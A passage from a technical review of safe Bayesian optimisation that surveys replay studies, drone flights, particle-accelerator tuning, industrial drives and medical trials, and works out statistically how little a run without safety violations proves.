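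An alternative is to restart from a safe backup when the data suggest a change. Li and colleagues point out that this trigger may not work reliably while the change is under way. TVSafeOpt doesn't have to detect changes, but its protection against drift makes it more cautious than necessary when nothing is changing, unless the user knows when ρ can be set to zero.

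## What have trials on machines, patients and records shown?

Most of the tests described so far were simulations, in which the researchers choose the function and an unsafe query does no harm. Recorded data are a harder test, because the values come from real people or animals and may not fit the learner's model. Live trials add drift, slow responses and faulty readings, and an unsafe query can cause damage.

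### Recorded data

In a replay, the learner chooses an input that someone has already tried and receives the recorded result. Sui and colleagues did this with about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. They derived 20 numbers to describe each film from the ratings of one group of users, then modelled each new user's rating as a linear function of those numbers. A film counted as safe if the user's rating was at least the mean of all ratings.

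Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely recommended an unsafe film. GP-UCB, which has no safety rule, recommended one much sooner. For one user, the seed set was *Return of the Jedi*, which they had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's next four recommendations were all safe, but GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was not.

This task was easier than real recommendation because the learner could choose only films that the user had already rated, and people tend to watch films they expect to like. Users had rated about 106 films on average, so a 300-round run had to repeat films for most of them. Each repeat returned the same rating, but the model treated it as new evidence and became overconfident.

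The second replay used 351 stimulations of injured rats' spinal cords, with 126 electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the electrode positions, and the leg muscles' response had to stay above a threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, while GP-UCB soon chose stimulations that fell short of the threshold. Sui and colleagues describe the application as therapy for patients, but this test involved no patients. They also fitted the kernel to the same recordings, which gave the learner a better model than a clinician would have for a new patient.

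### Flights with a drone

In the 30 safe drone flights of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the learner made its first three queries close together, near the starting gains. After certifying a region there, it spread its queries across the safe set, then concentrated them on the best part. The tuned drone completed its one-metre move quickly and smoothly.

In later flights, the same group tuned a different controller. Its two settings were a time constant, which determines how quickly the drone reacts, and a damping ratio, which determines how strongly it resists overshooting. At first, the only safety limit was on the average position error. Faster reactions reduced this error, so the learner certified time constants as low as 0.3, down from an initial 0.9. But fast reactions also amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed.

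The researchers blamed the safety function rather than the certificates. They added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rate of rotation, and the learner then stayed within both limits. The move requires about 0.4 radians per second, so the margin below the new limit was rarely more than 0.1.

The group also had the drone fly in a circle, starting at 1 metre per second. Speed was an extra input to the model, so flights at one speed helped certify settings at slightly higher speeds. The drone always flew at the highest speed for which the learner had certified settings as safe, and it reached 1.8 metres per second without a violation.

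### Two particle accelerators

In 2019, Kirschner and colleagues tested LineBO on SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They tuned between 5 and 40 settings to increase the energy of the laser's pulses. The safety limit was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the scientists who use the laser. The monitors that detect stray electrons were unavailable, so the test did not cover the electron losses that can damage the machine.

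The safe version kept the pulse energy above the minimum. It also improved faster than the version without a limit, because the limit ruled out many poor settings. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the previous expert setting. But machine time was limited, and the researchers show only a single run with 40 settings.

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, then tuned a proton accelerator at the same institute. Protons lost from the beam can damage this machine, so a protection system stops the beam (an "interlock") if a monitor's reading exceeds its limit. The learner adjusted magnet strengths to reduce these losses while respecting 224 limits. If a monitor had a warning level below its interlock level, the researchers used the warning level as the limit.

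An accelerator can't jump freely even between safe settings, because the feedback systems that keep the beam steady need time to settle after each change. The main version of the method therefore moved by at most 10% of the allowed range at a time. Without this restriction, the search took about one and a half times as long.

The table compares two safe versions of LineBO with three methods that have no safety rule. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method and Nelder–Mead is a classical search method.

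| Method | Safety rule | 5 magnets, low beam current | 16 magnets, full beam current |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineBO along estimated slopes, short steps | yes | No violation | Two runs, no interlock |
| LineBO along one coordinate at a time, short steps | yes | – | Interlock after 110 steps |
| CMA-ES | no | Violation at step 12, no interlock | Interlock after 50 steps |
| Nelder–Mead | no | Violations at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 | – |
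| LineBO without constraints | no | Interlock at step 19 | – |

At low current, the researchers first moved the magnets away from good settings. All the safe versions and CMA-ES then reduced the loss signal to about the same level, and the version in the first row was the fastest. At full current, the machine started close to its best settings, so there was less to gain. Overall, the first-row version matched or beat both CMA-ES and the human operators.

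The interlock in the second row shows how a safe method can fail on a real machine. For the full-current runs, Kirschner and colleagues had merged all 224 limits into one by modelling only the reading closest to its limit. The maximum of several smooth functions has a kink wherever a different function becomes the largest, and a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel fits such kinks badly. Noise is another possible cause. The model predicts a monitor's average reading, but the protection system reacts to individual readings, and these runs had no safety margin.

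The low-current test used a separate model for each limit and a margin of 10%. Each step took about 1.5 seconds of computing, compared with 0.01 seconds for LineBO without constraints. This more cautious set-up passed, but losses are smaller and the limits further away at low current, so the result is weaker evidence than a pass at full current would be.

An interlock also stops the beam before the monitors can record how serious a violation was, so a plot of the measured constraint values leaves out the worst moment of the run.

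The researchers also returned to SwissFEL, this time with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. They tuned 10 target positions for the beam (24, according to a figure caption) and observed no losses. CMA-ES reached a similar pulse energy without any safety rule. The trial did not test the certificates, because none of the methods came near the limit.

### Drives, vehicles and walking robots

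Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, applied SafeOpt to an industrial drive that positions objects with an error of less than a micrometre. They avoided SafeOpt's grid by turning each choice of query into a few numerical optimisation problems. One finds the potential maximiser with the widest interval. Another looks for a pair of points, one certified and one not, where a good enough reading at the first would certify the second. Sometimes no such pair exists, so the solver penalises pairs that fall short instead of rejecting them.

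Tracking was 30% better than with an earlier safe learning method, and better than with the manufacturer's automatic tuning. Tuning took a seventh of the computation that a grid search needed. The 30% is measured against another optimiser rather than the starting controller, so it can't be compared with the improvements on the drone or the accelerators.

In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues found 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on real hardware. Only 16 of them used safe exploration. The review classed six of these as laboratory demonstrations, five as work on industrial or scientific equipment, and two as work on walking robots. The other three used a robotic gripper, an autonomous racing car and a hockey-playing robot. The newest, from 2025, include work on a miniature racing car, an electric motor and positioning systems for the semiconductor industry.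 The vast majority of the 110 studies tuned fewer than ten settings.

Most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation, like the drone flights, used a constant confidence multiplier instead of a valid one. Their runs without safety violations are therefore evidence that a cautious constant often works, but they do not test the theorem.

The 2019 racing-car study by Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings, according to Stenger and colleagues. Most safe optimisation studies fix these settings in advance, but it is unclear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. A Lipschitz certificate avoids this problem, and Menn and colleagues used one in 2024 to tune a car's steering controller.

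On the accelerators, the settings depended partly on human judgement. Kirschner and colleagues chose the magnet ranges with the machine's experts. They recommend plotting the predicted safe set after the first measurement, so that an expert can shorten the length-scale if the set looks too large. They also watched these plots during the runs, so the operators may deserve some of the credit for a run without safety violations.

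### Trials on people

The review by Stenger and colleagues also lists 17 medical studies, mostly on exoskeletons, prostheses and other devices that help people move. None is among the review's 16 studies that used safe exploration. Most used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, including one that searched for patterns of nerve stimulation to produce chosen movements. A study of a robotic knee prosthesis used constrained optimisation, which permits constraint violations during the search.

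Experimenters can keep a trial safe without certificates if a clinician can name a range of settings that the patient will tolerate, because the learner can then search only within that range. Safe exploration becomes useful when the tolerable range differs between patients and nobody can state it beforehand.

The review focuses on robotics and control journals, so it can miss clinical work. The 2018 paper that introduced StageOpt, for example, also describes clinical experiments with spinal-cord stimulation.

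### How much did the settings improve?

The gains from these trials are hard to compare. The drone's score combined position, speed and control effort, the laser's was pulse energy, and the proton accelerator's was a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. Some researchers started from deliberately poor settings and others from good ones. Stenger and colleagues complain that the field mostly evaluates methods on single case studies. They have begun a shared set of tasks, so far made up of 34 variants of two simulated problems: a pole balanced on a cart and a pair of connected tanks.

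Noise can also make a gain look larger than it is. If a learner tries 30 equally good settings, the best of the 30 readings will on average be about two standard deviations too high. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed a noise level of 10% of the starting controller's score, so the best reading would look like an improvement of about 20% where there was none.

Researchers can avoid this error by not relying on the single best reading. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the gains with the highest lower bound, and Kirschner and colleagues measured the predicted best setting again every five or ten steps.

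### What can a run without violations prove?

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
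| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty clean drone flights are consistent with a failure rate of almost one flight in ten. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the flights were not equally risky. Only queries near the edge of the certified set really tested the method, since a query in the middle of a well-explored safe set is unlikely to fail. Many of the 30 were close to the start or to the best gains.

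The safety theorems also apply to whole runs, so a run of 30 drone flights counts as only one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail would take 299 runs without a failure. For the drone, that is about 9,000 flights of five seconds each, or about 12 hours in the air. For SwissFEL, at 15 minutes per run, it is about 75 hours of machine time.

That much testing is possible, but it would cover only one machine. A constant multiplier that works for one function can fail often for another, so a lack of failures on one drone may only mean that its score is an easy function to model.

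Comparing methods takes fewer trials than measuring the risk of any one method. The low-current accelerator test compared six methods, and only the three without a safety rule violated a limit. If we treat each method as a single run and assume that safety rules make no difference, the chance of this split is 1 in 20. This is moderate evidence that the rules reduced the risk, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for the risk that remained.

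A failure can also be more informative than a success. At full current, one of the three safe runs ended in an interlock. If the risk were 1% per run, the chance of at least one failure in three runs would be only 3%. Three runs are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on a failure rate of 1%, but confirming that rate would take about 300.
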